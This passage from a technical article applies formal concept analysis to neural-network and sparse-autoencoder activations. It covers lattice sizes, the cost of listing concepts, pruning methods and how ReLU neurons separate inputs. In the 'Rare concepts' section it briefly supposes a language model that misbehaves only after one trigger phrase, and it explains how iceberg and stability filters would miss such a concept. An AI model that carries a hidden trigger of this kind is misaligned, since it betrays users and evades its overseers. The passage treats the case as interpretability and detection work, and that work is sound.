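At a density of 0.1, the average is below the 12 of the local code because some rows are empty or identical. At 0.9, the average is slightly lower than at 0.5, and a completely full table has only one concept. The contranominal table with ten neurons also has a density of 0.9 but has 1,024 concepts, about 25 times the average, so density alone doesn't determine the size of a lattice.

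Endres and Földiák saw another drawback of dense codes besides the number of concepts. The concepts for individual stimuli have large intents, so one has to observe many neurons to identify them. A local code avoids this but can represent few items. Endres, Földiák and Priss describe sparse codes as a good compromise in a companion paper, *An Application of Formal Concept Analysis to Neural Decoding*. They calculate that about 40 extra neurons in a dense code would be enough to give every moment of a lifetime its own pattern.

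For a table the size of an SAE's, the average number of concepts is far below the ceiling. With 168,964 rows, 4,096 columns and crosses placed at random, 20 per row on average, the formula gives about 9.7 million concepts, against a ceiling of 1.8 × 10^11. Most of these concepts have two neurons in their intent, because a typical pair of neurons is active together on about four inputs, while only about one set of three in fifty is active together on any input. With 40 crosses per row, the average rises to about 107 million concepts, most with three neurons in their intent. Doubling the number of crosses therefore multiplies the average by 11 and the ceiling by about a million.

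Real activations, however, are not random, and they depart from the formula in both directions. Zhang and colleagues found SAE neurons that are active together ten or more times as often as chance would predict, including one pair at 18 times. A random pair would share about four tokens, but a pair at ten times chance shares about forty, which gives other neurons a larger group to divide. Some neurons are also active on more than half of all tokens. Such a neuron splits a large share of the existing extents and can nearly double the lattice, whereas a rare neuron splits few of them.

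Nested neurons reduce the number of possible concepts, because a neuron that lies entirely inside another allows fewer combinations. The nesting has to be exact, though. Zhang and colleagues count one neuron as lying below another if at least 70% of its tokens are in the other's region, but if even one token falls outside, requiring both neurons gives a different extent from requiring the smaller one alone. So a table can look strongly hierarchical to a person without having a much smaller lattice.

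### Measured sizes

Hirth and Hanika computed complete lattices for their fruit classifiers with Tanh units and a last hidden layer of either 16 or 32 neurons. For comparison, the last row of the table shows the average for tables with 131 rows in which every neuron is on or off with equal probability.

| Network | 16 neurons | 16, with negated columns | 32 neurons | 32, with negated columns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
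| ResNet50 | 5,872 | 133,130 | 165,009 | 3,803,799 |
| Inception V3 | 5,670 | 134,100 | 198,152 | 3,782,226 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 6,573 | 132,403 | 150,884 | 3,767,964 |
| random table | about 6,400 | about 139,000 | about 183,000 | about 3.9 million |

VGG16 had the smallest lattices with 16 neurons, at 5,200 concepts without negated columns and 126,487 with them. With 32 neurons and negated columns, VGG16 had 3,498,829 concepts and a smaller baseline network had 3,192,044.

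The rows in Hirth and Hanika's tables are almost certainly the 131 kinds of fruit rather than the 67,692 training images, although they don't state which. Their diagrams have kinds of fruit in the extents, and the number of concepts also fits 131 rows. A random table with 67,692 rows and 16 neurons, each active on about half the rows, would have about 65,500 concepts, nearly the maximum of 65,536. The networks have about a tenth of that, which is close to the average for a random table with 131 rows. The crosses in the tables come from the signs of the output weights, not from activations on images, so these lattices describe how the weights group the fruits. They don't show how large a lattice built from the images would be.

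All the measured lattice sizes are within about a fifth of the random average. Hirth and Hanika suggest that the size of the lattice is an upper bound on the number of concepts a network has learned. This bound is weak, because a table filled by coin tosses gives about the same one even though no learning was involved. The lattices may still group fruits differently from random ones, but counting concepts doesn't measure that.

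Albano and Chornomaz's theorem implies that a table with 16 neurons and no contranominal sub-table of size 5 has at most 2,517 concepts. All the measured lattices with 16 neurons are larger than that, so each of their tables must contain five neurons and five kinds of fruit such that each fruit lacks exactly one of the five neurons, and no two fruits lack the same one.

The number of rows limits how large the lattice can grow. A table of 131 fruits can have at most 2^131 concepts, or about 2.7 × 10^39, because each concept covers a different subset of the fruits. ResNet50's lattice grew by an average factor of 1.72 per neuron over the first 16 neurons, but by only 1.23 per neuron between 16 and 32. If it kept growing by a factor of 1.23, it would pass the limit at around 410 neurons. Hirth and Hanika's largest fruit classifiers have 512 neurons in this layer, and the ready-made ImageNet networks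 have between 1,024 and 4,096, so an exponential curve fitted to the two measured sizes would give impossible answers for many of the networks one might want to study.

### Counting the concepts of a given table

The ceilings and averages don't give the number of concepts in a particular table. According to Sakurai, Kuznetsov proved in 2001 that finding this number is #P-complete. #P is the class of problems that involve counting solutions when a computer can check each proposed solution quickly, such as counting the ways to make a logical formula true. A fast method for any #P-complete problem would yield a fast method for every problem in the class. Computer scientists know of no such method, and most doubt that one exists.

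The result concerns exact counts for tables of any shape, so it doesn't rule out exact counting for tables with few rows or few columns, or with very sparse rows. With 16 neurons, a computer can check which of the 65,536 sets of neurons are intents. With at most k crosses per row, it only has to check the subsets of each row. This is about a million subsets per row when k is 20, but about a trillion when k is 40. For larger tables, the count can be estimated, and Sakurai mentions that Kovács did this using a random model with fixed numbers of rows and columns. Such an estimate assumes that the cells are independent, which doesn't hold for SAE neurons.

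## Listing every concept and what it costs

A program can find the exact number of concepts in a table by listing them all. For the toy table it was enough to go through every set of neurons, but an SAE with 65,536 neurons has far too many sets for that. Close-by-One, an algorithm that Sergei Kuznetsov published in the 1990s, builds each concept from one it has already found:

1. Put the neurons in a fixed order and start with the top concept, which contains all inputs.
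2. Take a concept and add a neuron j that is not in its intent and comes after the neuron added last. The inputs in the old extent that activate j form the new extent, and the neurons they all share form the new intent.
3. If the new intent has gained a neuron that comes before j, discard the result. Otherwise output it and go back to step 2 with the new concept.

On the four pictures, the algorithm goes through these steps:

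| Old intent | Neuron added | New extent | New intent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | | all four pictures | none | output |
| none | n1 | both faces | n1 | output |
| n1 | n2 | monkey face | n1, n2 | output |
| n1, n2 | n3 | none | n1, n2, n3 | output |
| n1 | n3 | none | n1, n2, n3 | discard, gained n2 |
| none | n2 | both monkey pictures | n2 | output |
| n2 | n3 | none | n1, n2, n3 | discard, gained n1 |
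| none | n3 | spider | n3 | output |

The program reaches the bottom concept three times, but the concept passes the test in step 3 only once. Exactly one route to each intent passes the test, and it is the one that always adds the earliest neuron still missing. The program therefore never has to search the concepts it has already listed for duplicates.

Computing eight closures to find six concepts is no better than trying all eight sets of neurons. Putting n3 first reduces the count to seven, because adding n1 to n3 gives the bottom concept, which leaves no neurons to add on that branch. *Enumerating Maximal Bicliques from a Large Graph using MapReduce* (Mukherjee and Tirthapura, 2018) describes a graph search that uses almost the same test. It accepts a biclique only if every vertex that the closure added is still to be tried.

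### What polynomial delay promises

An algorithm runs in output-polynomial time if its total running time is bounded by a polynomial in the size of the table and the number of concepts. Polynomial delay is stricter because the time to find each new concept must be bounded by a polynomial in the size of the table alone. Close-by-One has polynomial delay. With m neurons, it computes at most about m² closures between two outputs, because it backs out of at most m levels and makes at most m failed attempts on each.

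Both guarantees limit the time per concept, but the number of concepts can still be exponential. A contranominal table with 100 neurons has 2^100 concepts, and listing a billion per second would take 40 trillion years. An output-polynomial algorithm can also be too slow when the output is small. Mukherjee and Tirthapura cite an older method whose running time is at most proportional to n³ times the number of maximal bicliques, where n is the number of vertices. With 200,000 vertices, this bound allows 8 × 10^15 steps per biclique.

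Polynomial delay ensures that a run stopped early will still have listed some concepts. But Close-by-One lists every concept that contains the first neuron before those that don't, so a partial list may cover only a small part of the lattice.

In practice, the fastest programs don't guarantee polynomial delay. The algorithm that Wang and colleagues published in 2026 outputs bicliques in batches, and the wait between batches can be exponential. It still listed all 19.6 billion maximal bicliques of one graph in 9.2 hours. An algorithm with guaranteed polynomial delay had listed 17 billion when it reached the 24-hour time limit.

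### How the biclique programs branch and prune

Most of these programs adapt the Bron–Kerbosch algorithm of 1973, which lists groups of mutually connected vertices in ordinary graphs. The search tracks three sets: the biclique built so far, the candidates that could still join it, and the excluded vertices, whose bicliques it has already listed. Each branch adds one candidate to the biclique and drops the candidates and excluded vertices on the other side that aren't linked to that candidate. If an excluded vertex could still join at the end, the biclique isn't maximal, so the program doesn't output it.

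To reduce branching, the program picks a pivot vertex and branches only on the pivot and on the candidates on the other side that have no link to it. Any biclique that contains none of these can't be maximal, because the pivot could be added to it.

Baudin, Magnien and Tabourier (2024), in *BBK*, run a separate search for each vertex on one side of the graph. In an activation table, a biclique that contains a given input can only contain neurons active on that input and other inputs that share a neuron with it, so the search can ignore everything else. The program starts with the vertex that has the fewest such relatives, removes it, and repeats. If b is the largest number of candidates this order allows, the worst-case running time is proportional to

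(u + e) × b × 3^(b/3),

where u is the number of vertices on the starting side and e the number of links.

Real graphs stay far below this bound. In the smallest graph that Baudin and colleagues tested, which links forum users to forums, b is 126 and 3^(b/3) is about 10^20, yet the search took 0.07 seconds. Better pruning would also gain little, because between 73% and 96% of the branches that ran to the end produced a maximal biclique on the four graphs with more than ten billion of them.

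Hsieh and colleagues moved the search to a graphics processor (GPU), a chip that runs many simple calculations in parallel. Exploring all branches level by level would take too much memory, so each group of threads follows one top-level branch to its end. Some branches are much larger than others, and in some cases the slowest group needed 21.4 times as long as the rest. Idle groups therefore take over parts of the unfinished branches. The program doesn't use pivots because good ones can take a long time to find. The analysis bounds memory and single steps, but not the number of branches.

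Wang and colleagues stop branching earlier. Once every remaining vertex lacks at most two links to the other side, the missing links form only paths and loops, and the program can write out all the maximal bicliques directly. It chooses its pivots so as to reach this point sooner. For v vertices, e links and β maximal bicliques, the worst-case running time is proportional to

e × 1.3954^v + v × β.

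The previous bound was e × 1.4142^v. In a contranominal table, every vertex lacks exactly one link, so the new program doesn't need to branch. But it still has to write out 2^k − 2 bicliques for k neurons, however efficient the search is.

The table below shows how far the three programs got. A dash means that the researchers did not report a run on that graph.

| Graph | Links | Maximal bicliques | BBK | GPU | Wang and colleagues |
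|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BookCrossing | 1.1 million | 54.5 million | 335 s | 622 s | 115 s |
| DBLP | 12.3 million | 4.9 million | – | 228 s | 8 s |
| TV-Tropes | 3.2 million | 19.6 billion | 31.6 hours | – | 9.2 hours |
| DVD-Ciao | 1.6 million | 109.8 billion | 5.5 days | – | – |
| MovieLens | 1.0 million | unknown | unfinished after a week | – | – |
| LiveJournal | 112.3 million | over 10^16 | – | – | unfinished after a day |

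The programs ran on different machines, so their times are only roughly comparable. On BookCrossing, which links readers to books, all three programs found exactly 54,458,953 maximal bicliques, which is some evidence that they are correct. The GPU program was faster than the older CPU programs that Hsieh and colleagues ran on this graph, but on DBLP, which links authors to publications, it took twelve times as long as a program running on a single CPU core. DBLP consists of many small communities, so the branches are short and the GPU spends most of its time fetching new branches.

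None of them can finish LiveJournal in a practical amount of time. The best run by Wang and colleagues listed 75 billion bicliques in a day, and at that rate listing 10^16 would take more than 350 years.

### An SAE's table next to the benchmarks

The largest SAEs that Zhang and colleagues studied for Gemma-2-2B have 65,536 neurons. With their 168,964 tokens, the activation table has 11.1 billion cells, or about 1.4 GB at one bit per cell. If 40 neurons are active on each token, only 6.8 million cells have a cross. Listing just the active neurons for each token takes about 14 MB, since two bytes can number all 65,536 neurons.

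Computing one closure in this table is fast. To find the tokens that activate five given neurons, a program combines five columns of 21 KB each. If a hundred tokens remain, it finds their shared neurons by comparing a hundred lists of 40 numbers. Both steps together should take well under a millisecond on an ordinary computer. If the program instead found the shared neurons by checking all 65,536 columns of the bitmap, it would have to read the full 1.4 GB each time, which takes about a tenth of a second at 14 GB per second.

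Storing the results is harder than fitting the search in memory. BBK used at most about 20 GB on any graph it finished, and the program that Baudin and colleagues compared it with typically used a tenth as much. At five neurons per intent and two bytes per neuron, 109.8 billion intents take up 1.1 TB, even if the program leaves out the extents and recomputes them when needed.

The time needed to list every concept depends on how many concepts there are, which the number of links predicts poorly. The next table compares the SAE's table with some of the benchmark graphs. The averages are links per vertex, with the side that has fewer vertices first.

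| Graph | Links | Density | Average links | Maximal bicliques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE table | 6.8 million | 0.06% | 103 and 40 | unknown |
| DBLP | 12.3 million | 0.0001% | 6 and 2 | 4.9 million |
| TV-Tropes | 3.2 million | 0.06% | 50 and 37 | 19.6 billion |
| Reuters | 1.0 million | 0.13% | 50 and 25 | 10.1 billion |
| DVD-Ciao | 1.6 million | 0.11% | 77 and 23 | 109.8 billion |
| MovieLens | 1.0 million | 4.4% | 266 and 166 | unknown |

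DBLP has nearly twice as many links as the SAE's table, but a typical publication has only two or three authors, so it has few combinations to list. TV-Tropes, which links works of fiction to their features, has a quarter of DBLP's links but 4,000 times as many maximal bicliques. The SAE's table is much closer to TV-Tropes than to DBLP in density and links per vertex.

Two graphs of similar size and density can differ greatly in how many maximal bicliques they have and how long these take to list. Baudin and colleagues give the example of two small graphs of user ratings, WikiLens with 27,000 links and FilmTrust with 35,000. FilmTrust has over 200 times as many maximal bicliques, and BBK took more than five hours on it, compared with ten seconds on WikiLens. The number of bicliques depends on how the neighbourhoods overlap, which none of the figures in the table measure.

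The number of bicliques doesn't fully determine the running time either. Discogs, which links music to 15 broad genres, can have at most 2^15 concepts and has 17,650 maximal bicliques. BBK took twenty minutes to list them, while the competing program took under five seconds. BBK relies on each vertex having few relatives, and in Discogs many vertices have over a hundred thousand.

An SAE's table may have the same problem. A neuron that is active on more than half of all tokens relates each of those tokens to more than 84,000 others, so leaving out unrelated tokens saves little work. Reuters, which links news documents to the words in them, is probably the best comparison. Each document has about 50 different words, and one word appears in 96% of the documents. BBK finished Reuters in 15 hours, but the SAE's table has over eight times as many rows as Reuters has documents.

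If the 6.8 million crosses were placed at random, the formula from the previous section would give about 4.25 million concepts on average. A program that lists 500,000 per second, close to what Wang and colleagues achieved on TV-Tropes, would need nine seconds. But SAE neurons are active together far more often than they would be by chance, and if the table has as many concepts as TV-Tropes has bicliques, the same program would need eleven hours. The experiments by Zhang and colleagues don't show which estimate is closer, because they use single neurons and selected intersections instead of the full lattice.

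### The cost of names

Once the concepts are listed, Zhang and colleagues use a language model, Claude Haiku 5.5, to work out what the tokens in each one have in common. Given 30 tokens from inside a concept's set and 30 from outside it, the model writes a rule of at most 20 words. They test the rule in a separate query, where the model gets only the rule and a new list of tokens and picks out the ones that fit.

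For a rough estimate of their procedure's cost, suppose the two queries together use 600 input tokens and 130 output tokens, at $1 and $5 per million respectively. Each concept then costs $0.00125. For comparison, a person who needed two minutes per concept and worked 2,000 hours a year would get through 60,000 concepts a year.

| Concepts | Listing, at 500,000 per second | Naming by a language model | Naming by people |
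|---|---|---|---|
| 65,536 (one per neuron) | 0.1 seconds | $82 | 1.1 years |
| 4.25 million (random table) | 9 seconds | $5,300 | 71 years |
| 19.6 billion (as in TV-Tropes) | 11 hours | $25 million | 330,000 years |

The prices and times are assumptions, and the totals change in proportion to them. Even if they are ten times too high, naming is by far the most expensive step. A language model makes naming a few million concepts affordable, but at 20 words each, 4.25 million names come to 85 million words that somebody would have to search or read.

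Many concepts also have too few tokens for this procedure, which shows the model 30 examples and tests the rule on others. In the random table, more than nine in ten concepts have exactly two tokens and two neurons.

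## Keeping a useful part of the lattice

Listing and naming every concept of a large SAE takes too much work, so researchers compute only part of the lattice. A made-up table of twelve pictures and four neurons shows how much the choice of method matters. Neuron n1 is active on cats and on every car except an unusual one. Neuron n2 is active on cats and sofas, n3 on all cars, and n4 only on a burning sofa.

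| Pictures | n1 | n2 | n3 | n4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 cats | × | × | | |
| 3 ordinary cars | × | | × | |
| 1 unusual car | | | × | |
| 3 sofas | | × | | |
| 1 burning sofa | | × | | × |

The table lists eight concepts. The last column gives each concept's stability, which is the share of subsets of its extent whose shared neurons are exactly its intent.

| Intent | Extent | Pictures | Stability |
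|---|---|---|---|
| none | everything | 12 | 0.91 |
| n2 | cats and all sofas | 8 | 0.93 |
| n1 | cats and ordinary cars | 7 | 0.82 |
| n1, n2 | cats | 4 | 0.94 |
| n3 | all cars | 4 | 0.50 |
| n1, n3 | ordinary cars | 3 | 0.88 |
| n2, n4 | burning sofa | 1 | 0.50 |
| all four | nothing | 0 | 1.00 |

### Large concepts

The simplest method is to keep the concepts with the most inputs. *Computing Iceberg Concept Lattices with TITANIC* (Stumme, Taouil and colleagues, 2002) calls the result an iceberg lattice because it is the top of the full lattice. The user sets a minimum support, which is the share of inputs an extent must contain. If the minimum is four of the twelve pictures, the first five concepts in the list remain, and the ordinary cars and the burning sofa are removed.

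The TITANIC program counts how many inputs activate each neuron, then each pair, and so on. Adding a neuron to a set can never raise the count, so once a set falls below the minimum count, the program can skip every larger set that contains it. The counts also give the closures. For example, the count is one picture for n4 and also one for n4 and n2 together, so n2 must belong to every intent that contains n4.

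On a table of 8,416 mushrooms with 80 properties, the full lattice has 32,086 concepts. The iceberg has 32 at a minimum support of 55%, 12 at 70% and 7 at 85%. None of the three includes "edible" or "poisonous", the properties that matter most to anyone eating the mushrooms, so each of these properties must apply to fewer than 55% of them. The remaining concepts combine properties such as a white veil and free gills, which nearly all the mushrooms have. Stumme and colleagues weren't trying to separate edible from poisonous mushrooms, and they call it an open problem whether icebergs could help with that.

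*Knowledge Cores in Large Formal Contexts* (2020) instead removes rows and columns from the table until every remaining row has at least p crosses and every remaining column has at least q. With p = 5 and q = 5,176, the mushroom table also yields 32 concepts, and 21 of their intents are in the 55% iceberg. A column needs thousands of crosses to stay, so this method favours common properties too.

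Iceberg lattices work best on tables with many strongly correlated properties. In the earlier SAE table with 65,536 neurons and 168,964 tokens, the average neuron is active on only 0.06% of the tokens, so a minimum support of 1% would remove most individual neurons before any intersections were considered.

### Stable concepts

The concept of all cars depends heavily on the picture of the unusual car. Only the eight of its 16 subsets that include this picture share n3 and nothing else, so the concept's stability is 0.5. A threshold of 0.8 removes this concept and the burning sofa but keeps the ordinary cars, which the iceberg dropped. Removing the concept of all cars is wrong for someone looking for cars, since n3 alone picks out all of them.

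Exact stability is hard to compute. The problem is #P-complete, like counting the concepts themselves, and according to *On mining complex sequential data by means of FCA and pattern structures*, it can take much longer than building the lattice. A cheaper measure is Δ, the smallest number of inputs a concept loses when one moves to a concept directly below it. With m neurons, Kuznetsov and Makhalova give bounds that amount to

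2^(−Δ) ≤ 1 − stability ≤ m × 2^(−Δ).

The concept "all cars" has a Δ of 1, so its stability is at most 0.5. For an SAE with 65,536 neurons, a Δ of 20 guarantees a stability of at least 0.94. A program can find Δ for one concept without building the lattice by adding each neuron outside the intent to it in turn and counting the inputs that remain.

Kuznetsov and Ignatov (2009), in *Concept Stability for Constructing Taxonomies of Web-site Users*, compared stability with size. They grouped visitors to a university's website by the online newspapers they read. Many of the 25 largest concepts corresponded to newspapers in the political centre that everybody read. The 25 most stable concepts included smaller groups, such as readers of a tabloid, of Cosmopolitan and of a magazine for professionals. So stability can find groups that an iceberg lattice misses, although the researchers relied on their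 own judgement that these groups were important.

Some evidence also suggests that stability filters out noise. Kuznetsov and Makhalova randomly flipped cells and tested how well estimates of stability ranked original concepts above spurious ones. The estimates scored above 0.7, where guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect ranking would give 1, but they got worse as the noise increased. Robustness gave the most consistent results. It generalises stability by keeping each input in the sample with a chosen probability instead of one half.

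But stability is biased against small concepts. The empty set always generates the bottom concept, so any other concept with k inputs has a stability of at most 1 − 2^(−k), which is 0.5 for one input and 0.75 for two. Most concepts in a random SAE table have two tokens and two neurons. Each token normally activates many other neurons too, so only the full pair generates the concept, and its stability is 0.25. Removing these concepts makes the lattice far smaller, but it would also remove any meaningful concept of that size.

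### Concepts that rebuild the table

Some reductions leave the lattice unchanged. *On Interpretability and Similarity in Concept-Based Machine Learning* (Kwuida and Ignatov, 2021) describes merging identical rows or columns and removing reducible ones, which equal the overlap of others. In the small table, the row of an ordinary sofa is the overlap of the cat row and the burning-sofa row, since those two share only n2. One cat, one ordinary car, the unusual car and the burning sofa are enough to produce all eight intents. These reductions make the concepts faster to list, but there are just as many to read. Merging rows also changes the number of inputs in each extent, so the original counts are still needed to calculate support or stability.

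To get fewer concepts, one can keep only those generated by a single neuron or a single input. A neuron generates the concept containing all inputs that activate it, and an input generates the concept containing all inputs that activate at least the same neurons. With n inputs and m neurons, there are at most n + m such concepts, or 234,500 for the SAE above. At the earlier estimate of $0.00125 per name, naming all 234,500 would cost about $290.

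In the small table, this keeps everything except the top and the bottom, including the cats, because each cat activates only two neurons. A token that activates 40 SAE neurons generates a concept whose members must activate all 40, and the token will often be the only member. The method therefore keeps descriptions with one neuron and with 40, but few of the short combinations in between, which were the reason for using formal concept analysis.

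Boolean matrix factorisation chooses concepts by the crosses they cover, aiming to cover every cross in the table with as few full blocks as possible. *Discovery of optimal factors in binary data* (Vychodil and Belohlavek, 2010) showed that the blocks can always be formal concepts, which are then called factors. Any full block lies inside a maximal one, so replacing it with that concept covers at least the same crosses without adding a block. *Discovery of factors in matrices with grades* (2013) extends the result to tables whose cells contain degrees instead of crosses, which could avoid the single activation threshold.

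The number of factors needed never exceeds the number of neurons, since each neuron's own concept covers its column. Deciding whether k factors are enough is NP-complete (*Greedy Discovery of Ordinal Factors*, 2023), so no known algorithm does it quickly for every table. In practice, programs use a greedy method that repeatedly picks a concept covering many uncovered crosses. This doesn't require listing all the concepts first (*Introduction to Formal Concept Analysis and Its Applications in Information Retrieval*, 2017).

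Factorisation can separate the meanings of a polysemantic neuron. If the small table contained only the cats and the ordinary cars, three neurons would be active, but two factors would cover all the crosses: cats with n1 and n2, and cars with n1 and n3. The polysemantic neuron, n1, would be active whenever either factor is present. An SAE does something similar with real numbers.

The result is less useful on the full small table. The greedy method picks n2 with its eight pictures, then n1 with seven, n3 with four, and finally the burning sofa for the one remaining cross. These are the four neurons' own concepts. Factorisation therefore keeps the rare picture, but it omits the concept of cats because the concepts for n1 and n2 already cover all its crosses. One can still recover this unambiguous intersection by recombining the factors.

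A complete cover also must include every stray cross. *From-Below Boolean Matrix Factorization Algorithm Based on MDL* (2019) chooses factors by description length, the number of bits needed to write down the factors and the crosses they leave uncovered. A factor is worth including if it saves more bits than it takes to write down. The burning sofa adds only one new cross, so listing that cross as an exception would probably take fewer bits.

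### Removing columns

Lattices become very large because of contranominal sub-tables, so another approach is to remove the neurons that appear in many of them. In *Attribute Selection using Contranominal Scales*, Dürrschnabel, Koyda and Stumme score each neuron by its contranominal influence. Every maximal set of k neurons that forms such a sub-table creates 2^k concepts, and the score divides these equally among the neurons in the set, giving each 2^k/k points.

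They kept the half of the columns with the lowest scores and compared the result with a random half:

| Table | All concepts | Low-influence half | Random half, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mushrooms | 238,710 | 426 | 8,563 |
| Student grades | 17,603 | 312 | 1,036 |
| Wikipedia edits | 14,171 | 65 | 833 |
| Wikidata sample | 21,923 | 323 | 1,397 |

The lattice is larger here because this mushroom table has 119 columns instead of 80. Every extent that remains is also an extent of the full lattice, so the method adds no new groups. To measure how much information remained, the researchers trained decision trees to predict a randomly chosen property from the others. On the mushrooms, the trees were right 98% of the time with the low-influence half and 92% with a random half. An older selection method by Hanika and colleagues did about as well, with 561 concepts and 97% accuracy.

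But a column is easiest to predict from others when the columns are redundant, and this method removes the columns that combine freely with others. In the small table, n1 and n3 each score 6 points, and n2 and n4 each score 4. Removing n1 and n3 leaves three concepts (all the pictures, cats and sofas, and the burning sofa) and loses every concept that distinguishes cats or cars.

The method would also be hard to apply to an SAE. Finding the largest contranominal sub-table is NP-complete, and the program took 33 minutes on the mushroom table, which has 119 columns and contains about 10^19 contranominal sub-tables of all sizes.

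### Rules and random samples

Rules can also summarise a lattice. An implication B → D holds if every input that activates all the neurons in B also activates those in D. In the small table, n4 implies n2. The other two rules are that no picture activates n2 and n3 together, and none activates n1, n2 and n4 together. The sets of neurons that satisfy all three rules are exactly the eight intents.

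The canonical basis is the smallest set of implications from which all others follow. It can be much shorter than the list of concepts. The mushroom table has 238,710 concepts, but its basis has 2,323 implications. The sparser Wikipedia table has 14,171 concepts and a basis of 4,575 implications. In the worst case, the basis is exponentially large too.

For an SAE, even an ordinary table could have a huge basis. Its 65,536 neurons form about 2.1 billion pairs. If 40 crosses per token were placed at random, about 94% of these pairs would never be active together, and nearly every such pair needs its own rule. The basis would then have roughly two billion rules, about 500 times the number of concepts in the table. Leaving out rules about combinations that never occur avoids this, but the remaining rules no longer determine the lattice.

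Exact implications are also fragile, because one exception breaks them. Stumme and colleagues therefore consider association rules as well, which hold for a stated share of cases. For example, 99.6% of mushrooms with a white veil and closely spaced gills have free gills. For neurons, such rules would still hold if an activation occasionally fell just below the threshold.

Random sampling also avoids listing every concept. Boley, Gärtner and Grosskreutz (2010), in *Formal concept sampling for counting and threshold-free local pattern mining*, use a random walk from concept to concept. The program accepts or rejects each proposed move with a probability set so that, over a long run, each concept comes up as often as the user wants. It is hard to know in advance how long the walk must be.

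A sample of concepts is useful for estimating properties of the whole lattice. If people could name 300 of 1,000 independently sampled concepts, we could estimate that about 30% of the lattice's concepts are nameable, with a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points. But a uniform sample from a random SAE table would consist mostly of two-token concepts, which are too small for the naming procedure. A sample is also unlikely to include any particular concept. If the lattice had 4.25 million concepts, a sample of 1,000 would have about a 1 in 4,250 chance of including a given one.

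### Pattern mining in hidden layers

Data miners have faced the same explosion in the number of patterns when searching the hidden layers of neural networks. In *What's in the Box?*, Fischer, Oláh and Vreeken (2021) looked for rules between sets of neurons in different layers. Their method tolerates noise and selects rules that together describe the activations briefly. Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues mined activation rules in graph networks, which take structures such as molecules as input. They aimed for a small set of rules that covers all the input graphs, with each rule adding information to the others. Both methods choose patterns jointly, whereas selecting by support or stability scores each concept separately and can return many near-duplicates.

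Bäuerle, Jönsson and Ropinski (2022), in *Neural Activation Patterns (NAPs)*, clustered images with similar activations across a whole layer instead of using combinations of neurons. They first averaged each unit's activations over all positions in the image and scaled the units to a common range. The process took about an hour per layer for large image classifiers, using 1% of the 1.2 million training images. Because the method compares whole patterns, it needs no threshold for each neuron and produces far fewer groups than a lattice does.

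Eight machine-learning practitioners gave short titles to some of the groups and mostly agreed. They called one group "winged animals" and another "yellow butterfly". The groups were examples chosen for the paper's figures, so we can't tell from this what share of all groups people could name. Another group showed people holding fish. Almost all the training images of one fish, the tench, showed a person holding it, so the network may have learned the context instead of the fish.

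In a given layer, an image belongs to at most one cluster, so a picture of a cat can't be in both a group of cats and a group of animals, as it can in a lattice. Clusters also lack the short list of neurons that defines a lattice concept. Bäuerle and colleagues state that their patterns are not a complete set of the concepts a model has learned, and their settings require at least five images per cluster.

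In the 2026 revision of their paper, Hirth and Hanika derive rules about neurons from background knowledge. They use subgroup discovery, a search for descriptions under which some property is unusually common. The search is limited to descriptions a person can already read, so it can't find a group that the background knowledge can't describe.

### Rare concepts

Common patterns can matter for safety. For example, a network that recognizes a fish by the person holding it may fail when no one is holding it. But some dangers are rare. Suppose a language model misbehaves only after one particular phrase, and three inputs in the table contain it. An iceberg with a minimum of four inputs would miss the concept formed by those three, and the concept's stability could not exceed 0.875 however consistently the neurons responded. Kuznetsov and Makhalova acknowledge that icebergs can discard interesting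 rare concepts and that such concepts tend to have low stability.

Other scores are less biased against small concepts. Cue validity calculates, for each neuron in the intent, the share of the inputs activating it that lie in the extent, then adds up these shares. The burning sofa gets 1/8 for n2 and 1 for n4, or 1.125 in total. This is the second-highest score in the small table, between the ordinary cars at 1.18 and the cats at 1.07. All the single-neuron concepts get 1. In Kuznetsov and Makhalova's noise tests, cue validity was among the best scores, though its performance varied widely between tables.

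However, researchers can't use cue validity to tell whether the burning sofa is a real concept. If n4 were a faulty neuron that had fired once by accident, the table and every score computed from it would be the same. Only more inputs can distinguish these cases. Since many similar inputs make a real concept stable, researchers can include many examples of whatever they are worried about.

They can also start from a single suspicious input and compute only the concepts that contain it. The burning sofa belongs to three concepts, which contain only that picture, everything that activates n2, and every input. An input with 40 active neurons can belong to as many as 2^40 concepts, but the search can be limited to its 40 single neurons and 780 pairs. At less than a millisecond per closure, computing all 820 takes under a second, and having a language model name the resulting concepts would cost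 about a dollar. This works however rare or unstable the concepts are, but someone has to find the suspicious input first.

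## When an intersection of neurons can pick out a concept

Pruning a lattice helps only if some of its concepts match ideas people have. Each concept's extent is the set of inputs on which several neurons are all active, and the geometry of the neurons limits which sets can arise this way. These limits are clearest for sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with a ReLU gate.

A ReLU neuron is active when its score, w·x + b, is positive, where x is the list of activations that the SAE receives, and w and b are the neuron's weights and bias. If x has two numbers, each input is a point in two dimensions, and the points with a score of zero form a straight line. The neuron is active on one side of that line. With three numbers the boundary is a plane, and with more it is still flat. The region on one side of a flat boundary is called a half-space.

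A region is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points. Half-spaces are convex, and so is any intersection of them, because if two points lie in all the half-spaces, the line between them does too. Each extent therefore consists of the inputs that fall inside a convex region with flat sides. Tětková, Brüsch and colleagues (2023) note in *On convex decision regions in deep network representations* that combining convex regions with "and" always gives a convex region, but combining them with "or" may not.

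### Separation by one neuron or several

The convex hull of a set of points is the smallest convex region that contains them. In two dimensions, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points. Zhang and colleagues use hulls to work out when ReLU neurons could separate a concept. Let C be the inputs in the concept and D all the others. The neurons separate the concept if all of them are active on every input in C and, for each input in D, at least one is inactive.

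- One neuron can separate C from D exactly when the hull of C and the hull of D have no point in common.
- Several neurons together can separate C from D exactly when the hull of C contains no point of D.

(With infinitely many inputs, the hull of C must also avoid points that the hull of D, or D itself in the case of several neurons, comes arbitrarily close to. This makes no difference for a finite table.)

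A neuron that is active on all of C is active on the whole hull of C. If it is also inactive on all of D, it is inactive on the whole hull of D, so the two hulls can't overlap. Conversely, if the hulls don't overlap, a flat boundary through the midpoint of the shortest line between them, at right angles to that line, separates them.

The region shared by several neurons still has to contain the hull of C, so no choice of neurons can exclude an input inside the hull. But a flat boundary can cut off any input outside it. If no input in D is inside the hull, one neuron for each input in D is enough, and usually a single boundary cuts off many inputs at once. If each of the other classes needs only one boundary to cut it off, a data set with ten classes needs at most nine neurons per class.

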